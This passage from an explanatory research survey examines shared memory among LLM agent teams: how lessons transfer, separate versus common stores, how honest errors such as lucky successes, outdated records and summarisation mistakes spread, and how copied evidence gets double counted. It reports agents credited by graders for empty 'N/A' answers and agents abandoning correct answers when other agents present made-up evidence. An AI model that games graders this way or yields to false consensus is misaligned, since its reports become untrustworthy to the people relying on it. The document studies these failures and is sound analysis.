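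The averages also hide losses. The two harnesses started with different scores on ten of the eleven benchmarks. The harness with the lower starting score improved on all ten, while the one with the higher starting score improved on six and got worse on four. On ParseBench, a test of document reading, Codex led by 63.4 to 52.3, but its score fell to 58.9 after DeepSeek's harness had worked on its bank. A low score leaves more room for improvement, which explains some of the difference but not the losses. A team that is already good at something therefore has a reason to be careful about whose lessons enter its store.

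Lessons from a stronger model can also do harm. In *MemCollab*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, lessons drawn from the work of the larger Qwen2.5-32B. On four sets of mathematics and coding problems, the small model's average accuracy was 57.1 percent without memory, 59.8 percent with lessons from its own work, and 55.0 percent with the larger model's lessons. The larger model's lessons raised accuracy by about a point on two of the sets and lowered it on the other two. Chang and colleagues think such lessons mix knowledge about the task with the habits of the model that produced them, such as a preferred way of solving a problem.

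Their remedy is to have several models attempt the same problem and compare a successful attempt with the others. A model then turns what made the difference into a rule about what to do and what to avoid. When an agent starts a new problem, it receives only rules for that type of problem, and only those from comparisons that included its own model. This raised the small model's accuracy to 71.6 percent. Most of the improvement came from the method of comparison, since accuracy reached 67.5 percent when Chang and colleagues compared the small model's attempts only with each other. Including the second model added about 4 points. The method also requires problems whose answers a program can check, and many lessons from office work don't come from such problems.

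Making a memory store readable by different agents is easier than making its lessons useful to them. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM software that ran the same memory layer under four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Memories stay private unless someone publishes them. On AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the software raised task completion from 69.6 to 73.2 percent. The agent that used the lessons had the same design throughout, so the test measured reuse rather than transfer between different agents. *MemCo* (2026) adds that the value of a shared lesson can depend on the receiving agent's environment.

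### Separate, common and hybrid stores

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of arranging a team's memory. The paper's system, LLMA-Mem, saves an event record after each task. Every few tasks, it groups records with similar lessons, and if a group contains at least two successes, it writes a workflow based on them. It also keeps notes on which agents are good at what.

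In the first arrangement, each agent has its own store but can still message the others during a task. In the second, all agents read and write one common store. In the third, a hybrid, agents keep their own event records but share workflows and statistics about the team. The hybrid seems like a sensible compromise, since an event record describes one occasion and a workflow is meant to be general.

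The researchers compared the arrangements on 100 coding tasks from MultiAgentBench, a benchmark for teams of agents, with Qwen3-32B as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the agents' work and how well they communicated. The main measure, AAS, takes the average score so far after each task and then averages those averages:

$$\text{AAS} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} S_i\right)$$

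Here $S_i$ is the mean of the two grades on task $i$, and $T$ is the number of tasks. This is an odd way to measure learning over time, because early tasks count in far more of the averages than late ones. With 100 tasks, the first 50 carry about 84 percent of the weight, even though that is when the agents have the least to remember. The table therefore also includes the plain average.

| Arrangement | Task score | Communication score | Plain average | AAS |
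|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.2 | 44.2 | 46.7 | 48.0 |
| Separate stores | 49.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| Common store | 46.8 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 48.6 |
| Hybrid | 46.5 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 46.9 |

Separate stores performed best on every measure, and the hybrid did worse than no memory. The common store was slightly better than no memory on AAS and slightly worse on the plain average.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to the agents' roles. One agent in a coding team may divide up the work while others write, debug or check the program, and advice from one role can mislead an agent in another. This could happen with one stored workflow, which tells the first agent to create a program file immediately, before any planning, and tells the second to contact the first and then add whatever is missing. An agent that checks the program has little use for either instruction. Even for its owner, the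 workflow succeeded 24 times and failed 22 times.

The result is suggestive, but it comes from one model and one kind of work. Separate stores and the common store differ by only 0.8 points in AAS, and Wu and colleagues give no margin of error. They also did not test their explanation directly, for example by letting agents share only with others in the same role. All eight agents on the reporting team query the same database for similar reports, so the result is not a good reason to keep one agent's timeout lesson from the other seven.

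LLMA-Mem's best-known results come from agents with separate memory stores. Across four models and three kinds of task (coding, research and work with databases), memory improved AAS in 11 of 12 combinations, by 0.3 to 5.9 points. This is evidence that memory helps agents, but not that sharing it does. Wu and colleagues also report token savings of up to 172 percent compared with two other memory systems. A saving can't exceed 100 percent, so this presumably means that the other systems used up to 172 percent more tokens. LLMA-Mem used fewer tokens mainly because it gave agents short workflows instead of long records.

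The researchers also varied the size of the team on 16 research tasks:

| Agents | AAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tokens per task | AAS, Qwen3-32B | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8 | 54,000 | 53.2 | 45,000 |
| 3 | 59.0 | 140,000 | 59.2 | 108,000 |
| 5 | 62.6 | 280,000 | 58.5 | 216,000 |
| 7 | 62.2 | 344,000 | 61.0 | 228,000 |

Three of the four models did best with seven agents, so larger teams usually helped. But the gains were uneven, and larger teams used more tokens. With Qwen3-32B, going from three agents to five doubled token use and slightly lowered the score.

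LLMA-Mem's hybrid, in which the agents shared all workflows, performed poorly, but other mixtures of local and shared memory may still work. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) tested a more gradual approach. The system first condenses each user's sessions into local lessons, then updates the shared store with only the accepted changes. This shared store was smaller, took fewer tokens to build and led to better results than one built directly from the raw sessions.

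### The argument for private memory

Wu and colleagues worry that a lesson from one role will mislead an agent in another. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) raises a broader concern, that specialised agents will become alike. Agents that run on the same model differ only in their instructions, tools and memory. If an agent that reviews software designs and one that critiques formal arguments both load the same large collection of lessons, they may start to approach problems in the same way and miss the same errors, which would make having both less useful.

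Cuadros and colleagues accept that too little sharing is also harmful, because agents repeat each other's mistakes and their discoveries go no further. They therefore propose four layers of memory, each with its own amount of review:

| Layer | What it holds | What it is meant to prevent | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-local memory | An agent's own methods, constraints and typical failures | Specialised agents becoming alike | None by default; an agent's record can move up if it matters to other agents |
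| Shared institutional memory | Events, decisions, principles and lessons for several agents | Repeated errors and isolated knowledge | Evidence and explicit approval; corrections replace old versions without erasing them |
| Archive memory | Historical records and research material | Having to approve every old document | A record of provenance and care in retrieval, but no approval of each item |
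| Project continuity memory | The current state of a job and notes for whoever takes over | Temporary details being mistaken for lasting knowledge | Light, local and often temporary |

How much review a record needs depends on its use. An institutional lesson is meant to change how several agents behave, so it needs more review than an archived report, which is kept for agents to look up. The system can store thousands of old documents without approval, provided that agents do not treat them as current lessons.

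Software can approve some lessons in place of a person. Cuadros and colleagues think that automatic tests suit lessons whose effects are easy to measure, and that software can apply principles written by people to large numbers of candidate lessons. They would keep human approval for qualities that are hard to measure, such as good judgement or whether the agents remain different from one another. Human approval adds delay, and the approver may be biased or not understand the subject.

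The timeout lesson matters to eight agents, so it qualifies for the institutional layer, but that layer does not distinguish between a team and the whole organisation. A reviewer could therefore follow the scheme and still send the lesson to the checkout team. The scheme needs a team store between the first two layers, or at least a statement of each lesson's scope.

Cuadros and colleagues make clear that this is an argument, not an experiment. They illustrate it with records from one running system, which had 12 event records and 8 principles, all the principles having been approved by one operator. A new agent joined the system and could read the shared records, while its own memory stayed separate. Nobody measured whether the agents remained different, or whether a common store would have made them alike. Wu and colleagues' comparison fits the argument, but they measured how well the teams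 worked, not how similar the agents became.

### March's model of organisational learning

The idea that an organisation can lose useful variety by teaching its members too well long predates AI agents. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation of 50 people trying to learn 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Each person starts with a belief of 1, −1 or no opinion on each fact, chosen at random. The organisation also has a "code" of accepted beliefs and practices, which initially contains no beliefs about the facts.

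In each round, a person has probability $p_1$ of adopting each belief in the code that they disagree with. At the same time, the code moves towards the majority belief among people whose beliefs are correct on more facts than the code's, at a speed that depends on $p_2$. People do not learn directly from each other, and neither they nor the code can check a belief against reality. Eventually everyone agrees with the code on every fact, and after that no belief can change, even if it is wrong.

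March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. The final beliefs were more accurate when people adopted the code slowly, and most accurate when the code also learned from them quickly. Adopting the code helps a person at first, because the code is usually more accurate than the average member. But the code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it, and when people adopt it quickly, they stop disagreeing before it has learned from them.

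A smaller version makes the mechanism easy to calculate. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, considers a single fact about which the code is wrong and only one member is right. In each round the code learns from that member with probability $q$, and the member adopts the code's wrong belief with probability $p$. If the code learns, the truth eventually reaches everyone. If it fails to learn and the member gives in, the truth is lost. If neither happens, they go another round. The chance that the truth survives is therefore

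$$\frac{q}{1-(1-p)(1-q)} = \frac{q}{p+q-pq}$$

With $q = 0.5$, the chance is 91 percent when $p$ is 0.1 and 53 percent when $p$ is 0.9. If the code is already right, a high $p$ only spreads the truth sooner. Fast adoption therefore saves time when the organisation is right and can make an error permanent when it is wrong. (March's full model has a complication that this formula lacks: when people adopt the code quickly, the final beliefs are more accurate if the code learns slowly.)

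Only some members need to be slow to adopt the code's beliefs. March found that, for the same average speed, a mixture of fast and slow adopters ended up with more accurate beliefs than a group whose members all adopted at the same speed. Jo shows why with an example of two members who are both right while the code is wrong. If each adopts the code's wrong belief with probability 0.5, the chance that both do so in the same round is 25 percent. If one adopts it with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the chance is 9 percent. But in March's simulation the slow adopters contributed most of the new knowledge while the fast adopters gained most from it, so individuals had little reason to be slow.

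New members can also supply variety. March let each fact change with a probability of 2 percent per round. With a fixed membership, the code became more accurate at first, then declined until it was no better than chance, because everyone had come to agree and nobody noticed the changes. When each person had a 10 percent chance of being replaced each round, the code stayed moderately accurate. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some of them disagreed with the code in useful ways.

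March was writing about people, and the comparisons with AI agents are less exact than his simulation. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) refers to the general theory of organisational learning, in which companies turn experience into routines that guide what they do. It simulated companies of language-model agents, in which a judge wrote lessons into a shared playbook. Three companies whose lessons were mostly about markets started afresh at every major change in technology. A fourth, whose fifteen lessons were all about how to test business ideas, changed its business only three times and kept the same method throughout. This suggests that shared memory can shape a whole organisation, but the simulation covered only four companies and does not show that adopting lessons more slowly would have helped them.

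*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) is closer in form to March's model. It presents a mathematical model of an AI system that learns from a population's beliefs and also influences them. In this model, separate systems for particular groups and topics preserved specialised knowledge and improved learning more reliably than a single global system, although each covered less. But the paper models AI trained on people's beliefs, not agents reading records from a store.

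March's assumptions also differ from the conditions a company's agents work in, in two important ways. First, an agent can often test a belief, as the reporting agent did when it raised the timeout and the report succeeded. Second, March's model assumes that every fact has one right answer for the whole organisation, so variety is useful only until the code has found it. But before the reporting team's upgrade, that team needed a timeout of 30 seconds while the checkout team needed 5, so no single timeout would have been right for both.

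## How do honest mistakes enter memory and spread?

An agent can record a wrong lesson even when nobody is trying to deceive it. The task may have succeeded by luck, the lesson may apply in fewer situations than its wording suggests, it may no longer be true, or a model may have distorted it while summarising. Agents that retrieve the lesson tend to copy it, and the records of their work can then pass on the same mistake.

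### Lucky successes

A memory system that learns from successful tasks can store a bad method, because agents sometimes get the right result for the wrong reason. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on five test websites, including an online shop, a map and the code-hosting site GitLab. WebArena's automatic grader accepted 7,937 attempts. A language model then reviewed the records of these attempts and classified 412 of them, about 5 percent, as successes due to luck.

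In 345 of the 412, the agent gave no answer. Some WebArena questions have the answer "N/A" because nothing on the site fits the description, and the grader could accept an empty reply to such a question. In one case, the grader marked the agent correct after it looked at a list of projects, noted that it still had to check the user's activity, and stopped.

Two people checked a sample of 200 accepted attempts, half of which the judge had flagged as lucky. Excluding the few cases they disagreed on or could not decide, they confirmed that 86 of 94 flagged attempts were lucky, and found 3 lucky successes among 100 attempts the judge had passed as genuine. The judge passed more than 7,500 attempts in all, so the real number of lucky successes could be well above 412.

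When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with pass or fail labels, agents' later success rates fell on all five websites, by 1.8 to 8.5 percentage points. The map site had the most "N/A" or "None" cases and the largest drop. But the change also removed the judge's explanations of why other attempts had failed, so lucky successes may explain only part of the drop.

### Narrow lessons stated too broadly

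The reporting agent that wrote "our Postgres needs a 30-second timeout" had seen one report fail on one database. It could not tell from that whether the failure depended on the database, the length of the query or the time of night. It left all three out of the rule, so the rule seemed to apply to the checkout team's payment page as well.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake. AI agents were left alone for 30 hours on a simulated island with objects to carry, stack and throw, and they kept notes in text files. One agent recorded as a fact that it could not place a rock, then tried again at a greater height and succeeded. It corrected the note only because it happened to repeat the attempt, which an agent that trusts its notes has little reason to do.

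### True lessons that go out of date

The timeout lesson went out of date when the reporting team upgraded its database in June. But the nightly reports still succeeded, so no agent had a reason to question the lesson. Agents using a system like cq could even keep raising its confidence score by confirming it after every successful report.

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harm outdated records can do. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it on the table. Their memory held records of 252 successful runs, but some commands in those records followed an older version of the rules. Agents using the model Qwen2.5-14B completed 72.4 percent of 134 tasks without the records and 20.1 percent with them.

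Updating the wording of the old commands in the records raised success to 82.1 percent, although this changed just 19 of 877 lines. Cutting the records to about an eighth of their length raised it only to 23.1 percent, so length was not the main problem. The old records were less harmful to a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, whose success fell from 87.3 to 69.4 percent with them and rose to 88.1 percent with the updated ones. An obsolete command is easier to notice than an unnecessarily long timeout because it fails when an agent uses it.

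### Errors made in summarising

Records of whole tasks are long, so many systems have a model condense them into short lessons. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested this step with useful material, either problems the agent had already solved without memory or problems that came with correct solutions. The models still left out useful details and added rules that the material did not support. The same records could also produce quite different memories depending on the order and grouping in which the model processed them, so two teams with identical experience could end up with different lessons.

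The damage can build up when a model repeatedly rewrites its summaries. In one comparison by Song and colleagues, an agent without memory completed 64.2 percent of WebArena tasks. Adding new lessons while leaving the old ones unchanged raised this to 70.1 percent. When the model could also edit and merge existing lessons directly, success fell to 54.6 percent. Both versions drew new lessons from several attempts at each task in the same way, so the difference came from letting the model rewrite old lessons.

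### How agents copy what they retrieve

Much of the later research on these errors builds on experience following, a pattern named in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps when the stored example is right, but when it is wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the error. If the system saves that attempt too, the next agent may find two wrong examples instead of one.

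Xiong and colleagues tested three agents: one that writes code to answer questions about patient records, one that plans a car's path, and one that identifies attacks on network devices. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The researchers varied which of the agent's own attempts entered its memory:

| What the system adds to memory | Patient records: correct | Driving: successful | Network attacks: correct |
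|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing none. The patient-records agent then answered only 13 percent of the questions correctly, so roughly seven out of eight new examples in its memory were wrong. When it stored only correct attempts, it had fewer than half as many examples but answered three times as many questions correctly. In the driving test, storing only the attempts that a language model approved still left the agent worse off than with its original examples, because too many of the approved attempts were bad. Storing only correct attempts requires knowing the right answer to every task, and a company's agents usually don't know it.

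These tests mostly used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, but Song and colleagues found a similar decline with GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran two existing memory systems, AWM and ReasoningBank, on a long series of programming tasks. Both systems helped at first, but later, as their stores grew to 270 and 665 entries, agents using them did worse than agents with no memory. Song and colleagues suggest that new entries may have pushed useful older ones out of the search results, and that agents may have kept retrieving misleading ones.

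### Three failed tasks on GitLab

In the same research, a WebArena task asked which GitLab projects with more than 100 stars (marks of interest from other users) a user had contributed to. The expected answer was "N/A". An early version of Hippo, the memory system that Song and colleagues were developing, let the model that writes the lessons see this answer. The model then wrote a poor lesson, which advised agents to return "N/A" if no project passed the threshold.

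The advice is correct as a conditional statement, but it gave agents no way to find out whether any project passed the threshold, and it suggested an answer in advance. Agents retrieved it for three related tasks whose correct answers were the names of particular projects. They answered "N/A" and failed all eight attempts at each task.

A later version of Hippo produced a procedure instead: open the list of projects, select the user's own, sort them by number of stars and check the numbers. With this lesson, the same three tasks succeeded in all eight attempts, as did a fourth related task.

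Song and colleagues had made two changes between the two versions. The new version no longer learned from lucky successes as if they were genuine, and it no longer showed the expected answer directly to the model writing the lesson. Either change could explain the better lesson, so the case does not show that filtering out lucky successes caused the improvement. They also give no results for these tasks without any lesson. The agents' wrong answers matched the advice they had retrieved, so the advice probably contributed, but the agents might have failed without it too.

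### Deleting a false belief

Cloos and colleagues ran a cleaner test of whether a stored error lowers performance. Thirteen agents using Claude Opus 4.7, which had already spent 30 hours on the island, each had an hour to pursue each of four goals. The researchers compared them with 13 agents whose notes were empty. Experience generally helped. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. But the two groups did about equally well at building the tallest possible tower, and two experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

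Agent 7, one of the weakest tower builders, had mistakenly written in its notes that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief, left the rest of the notes unchanged, and ran the agent five times with each version of the notes. It built significantly taller towers without the false belief.

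Only the notes differed between the two versions, so this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the GitLab case. But the experiment involved a single agent, which the researchers chose because it was doing badly, and a belief that the agent had written for itself. It did not test whether another agent would have trusted the same note.

Deleting a true lesson had mixed effects. Agent 1 had discovered that it could throw a block higher while jumping. After the researchers erased this technique, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the highest point, up from 60 seconds. But it did better when the goal was to get as many objects as possible up there, probably because it went back to placing them, which is slower but more reliable. The technique was correct, but the agent had been using it for a goal it did not suit.

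### Propagation and reproduction

Erasing every mention of a belief is harder once it has influenced new lessons that agents write. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways an error can persist. In propagation, an agent retrieves a faulty lesson and the error affects its work. In reproduction, the record of that work is used to write a new lesson, which repeats the error.

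Suppose that in July, after the database upgrade, an agent reads the timeout lesson from March, sets the limit to 30 seconds and completes the report. The lesson has now propagated, and the agent truthfully records that the report succeeded with a 30-second limit. In August, a model reproduces the lesson when it reads the July records and writes a new lesson that the report needs 30 seconds. If someone then deletes the March lesson, the August one remains. It also looks more trustworthy, because it is newer and seems to rest on its own evidence.

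Wang and colleagues break the chance of this happening into three parts. Call a lesson a parent of a new lesson if an agent had it in its context while doing the work that the new lesson draws on. Let $q$ be the chance that a new lesson has at least one faulty parent, $\alpha$ the chance that such a lesson is faulty too, and $\eta$ the chance that the store then accepts it. The chance of a faulty lesson with a faulty parent entering the store is

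$$q \times \alpha \times \eta$$

If these are 40, 50 and 90 percent, for example, 18 of every 100 new lessons will be of this kind. Halving any one of the three would halve that number. The formula covers only one step, so it does not show that errors must multiply over time.

To study longer periods, the researchers let agents update their memories over ten rounds of 50 tasks. After each round they froze the memory and tested the agents on separate tasks. They used three models on three benchmarks: ALFWorld, a simulated online shop called WebShop, and ScienceWorld, which has tasks from elementary science. The final results, averaged over the nine combinations, were:

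| What the agent keeps | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No memory | 40.6% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Lessons drawn from those records | 49.0% |
| Both records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary advice written for each task | 59.9% |

In the last version, which Wang and colleagues call Anti-Persistence, a model can use the stored records to write advice for the current task, and the system then discards the advice. The paper's title overstates these results. Agents with stored lessons did better than agents without memory in all nine combinations, but worse than agents with plain records in seven of them.

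A narrower comparison changed only whether the system kept or discarded the advice. Keeping it lowered success in all four combinations tested, by between 3.3 and 28 points. This is consistent with stored lessons reproducing errors, but it could also be because advice written for the current task fits that task better than advice written for an earlier one.

The researchers also looked for reproduction directly by tracing which lessons had which parents. They flagged a lesson if agents succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often on tasks where they retrieved it than on those where they did not. In most of six combinations, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest difference was 55 points. However, agents may retrieve certain lessons mainly for hard tasks, so a parent and its descendant could both be flagged without either being wrong.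 Wang and colleagues do not report how many lessons were in each group and treat the result only as an association. Reproduction is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation for some of the decline.

Their evidence for propagation is more direct. They gave one model 30 tasks from AppWorld under three conditions. It completed 23 percent without stored skills, 40 percent with correct skills and 20 percent with wrong ones. With wrong skills, the agent completed only about one task fewer than with none, a far smaller drop than the 52 points that Li and colleagues found with outdated commands. The harm from a wrong lesson evidently varies widely, and results from one kind of task don't reliably predict results from another.

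### Mistaken agents in a group

Cloos and colleagues noticed that different agents on the island had recorded different false beliefs. They suggested that agents could correct each other by sharing what they had found, but did not test this. Whether it would work depends partly on how an agent responds when others contradict one of its correct beliefs.

Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested this with 13 models and 4,838 multiple-choice questions. An agent first answered each question alone, then answered again after joining a conversation in which the other agents all supported the same wrong answer with made-up evidence. The researchers compare the result to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory, such as that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

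In a second version, a model condensed the conversation into a short summary of its conclusions. The agent then answered in a new conversation with only this summary as background, much as it would after retrieving a note from a memory store. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, for six of the models:

| Model | During the conversation | Later, from the summary |
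|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% |

For 12 of the 13 models, the summary misled the agent less often than the live conversation, perhaps because it left out some of the persuasive detail. Most models still gave up at least a fifth of their correct answers. GPT-5 was misled least often by the summary. Larger models were not always harder to mislead. In the Qwen3 family, the largest model was misled by at least one version of the test slightly more often than the smallest.

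Xu and colleagues ran another version in which the misleading agents had assigned roles, such as an expert who endorses the false claim. This misled most models more often during the conversation. The figures for summaries of those conversations are hard to use because some contradict each other. GPT-5 reportedly lost only 1.7 percent of its correct answers, yet its overall error rate rose from 17.6 to 39.3 percent. These figures cannot both be true of the same set of questions.

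The misleading agents in this study followed a script, so it measures how one agent reacts to a mistaken group, not how a group becomes mistaken. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studied groups in which no agent was told to deceive. Three agents discussed a question after one or more of them had read a passage containing a relevant false claim. Reading such a passage lowered the accuracy of an agent working alone by 12 to 43 percentage points.

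When only one of the three agents was misinformed, the group usually still reached the right answer. Becker and colleagues compared the discussion with a simple majority vote among three separate answers from the same model, one of them given after reading the false passage. Discussion was never significantly better than this vote, so it does not explain the group's success. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others.

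Discussion helped when at least two of the three agents were misinformed, raising accuracy by up to 24 points over a simple vote, although one of the three models benefited on only some kinds of question. But correct agents seldom got a mistaken agent to change its answer. In groups of five, only 10 to 36 percent of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. A correct majority mostly won by outvoting the others.

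A group can therefore give the right answer while one member still holds the wrong belief and may record it in shared memory. Whoever retrieves that record later may not see the other agents' answers or know there was a vote. According to *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), agents that rely only on shared memory almost always repeat a false belief if nothing else in the store contradicts it.

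## Does agreement between agents count as evidence?

Agreement between agents is good evidence only to the extent that each agent could have discovered on its own that the claim was wrong. Five agents that each test a database and get the same result provide five pieces of evidence, but if one agent tests it and four others copy its note, there is still only one. The records in a shared store can look alike in both cases, so counting them may make a repeated error look like a well-supported lesson. Language models may make the same mistake when they read the records. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that repeating an assertion could sway a model about as much as attributing it to several different speakers.

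### Five records, two sources

Suppose the company is considering the timeout lesson for its organisational store and finds five records that support it:

| Record | Text | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A | The nightly report failed at 5 seconds and worked at 30 | The reporting agent's own test |
| B | Our Postgres needs a 30-second timeout | A teammate's summary of A |
| C | Set Postgres timeouts to 30 seconds | A finance agent's rewording of B |
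| D | Stock queries fail at 5 seconds and work at 30 | A warehouse agent's own test, on another database |
| E | If Postgres is slow, allow 30 seconds | A help-desk agent's note based on D |

A simple count finds five agents on four teams in agreement. Lineage gives a smaller number. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) defines the roots of a record $r$ by following the links to its parents, the earlier records it came from:

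$$\text{Roots}(r) = \begin{cases} \{r\} & \text{if } r \text{ has no parents} \\ \text{the roots of all its parents, combined} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Record C is based on B, which is based on A, and E is based on D. The five records therefore rest on two sources, A and D. If a sixth agent summarised C and E, the summary would also be based on A and D, so there would still be two sources.

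Counting copied reports as independent evidence would make the company far too confident in a lesson. Suppose the lesson is as likely to be true as false before anyone reports on it, and an independent report is right 80 percent of the time. Each independent report in favour then multiplies the odds that the lesson is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Two such reports make the odds 16 to 1, which leaves a 6 percent chance that the lesson is false. If the company also counted three copies as independent reports, it would calculate odds of 1,024 to 1 and a 0.1 percent chance that the lesson is false, which is about 60 times too low.

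The smaller count can still be too high. If the finance agent had not recorded that it read B, C would look like a third source. Separate roots can also share a cause. If the two databases run on the same server and it was overloaded that night, one temporary fault could explain both A and D.

### Repeated reports that add something

Sometimes a record with a parent contains new evidence. The finance agent might read B and then run its own query on the reporting database to check whether 5 seconds is too short. Its note would depend partly on B, but it would be stronger evidence than a copy.

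In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much agreeing reports are worth as evidence when their errors are correlated. In their artificial problems, two sources each produce three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65 percent of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source, from 0 (the reports err independently) to 1 (they are copies). When all three reports from a source agree, they are worth 3 independent reports at a correlation of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 at full correlation.

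A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once, but this is exactly right only when the reports are copies. Shao and colleagues tested the instruction on four models. When the reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it in all 744 problems, and their answers got worse because they had been combining the reports almost perfectly without it. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 of the 744, yet its answers improved. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers got worse when the reports erred independently and improved when they were copies. A company therefore can't tell whether such an instruction helps by checking whether its agents follow it. The prompts also stated how reliable and how correlated the reports were, which users of a real memory store seldom know.

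### Agreement without copying

Agents can make the same mistake without reading each other's notes, because many run on the same model and different models often learn from similar data. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this in nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer most of 100 people chose counted as correct.

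Kohli used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a group of correlated voters is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

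The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent if they had erred independently. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of that gap. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them. The test may slightly overstate the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth only two to two and a half independent votes on three other tasks, including one where its accuracy was about 93 percent.

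Asking one model several times is a weaker check still. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) took nine wrong answers from a DeepSeek model and eight from a Claude Sonnet model, and generated three more answers to each question. All three supported the original mistake in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Sonnet cases. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a reworded answer is not necessarily new evidence. Discussion between models does not necessarily help either. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of models reached identical answers more often than groups of people did, and that on one version of the task the models agreed almost completely, mostly on wrong answers.

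These results also limit what a company can learn from diverse confirmations, which cq is designed to favour. Confirmations from three organisations make it less likely that they all copied the same note, but if all three use the same model, they may still share its errors.

### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

The problem of copied evidence is older than language-model agents. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, studied websites that copy facts from one another without saying so. Their example has five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about everyone, while sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3, and source 5 adds an error of its own:

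| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
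| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gives the wrong employer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Without the two copiers, the vote is right for everyone except Carey, for whom the three remaining sources each name a different employer. Source 1 has the best record on the other researchers, so giving its vote more weight produces the right answer for Carey too.

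To find the copiers, Dong and colleagues look for shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often give the same correct answer, since there is only one. They are much less likely to make the same mistake independently, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose each source is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, there are $n$ equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies any given answer with probability $c$. The chance that two sources give the same wrong answer is then

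$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{n} \text{ if they are independent,} \qquad \varepsilon c + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n}(1-c) \text{ if one copies the other.}$$

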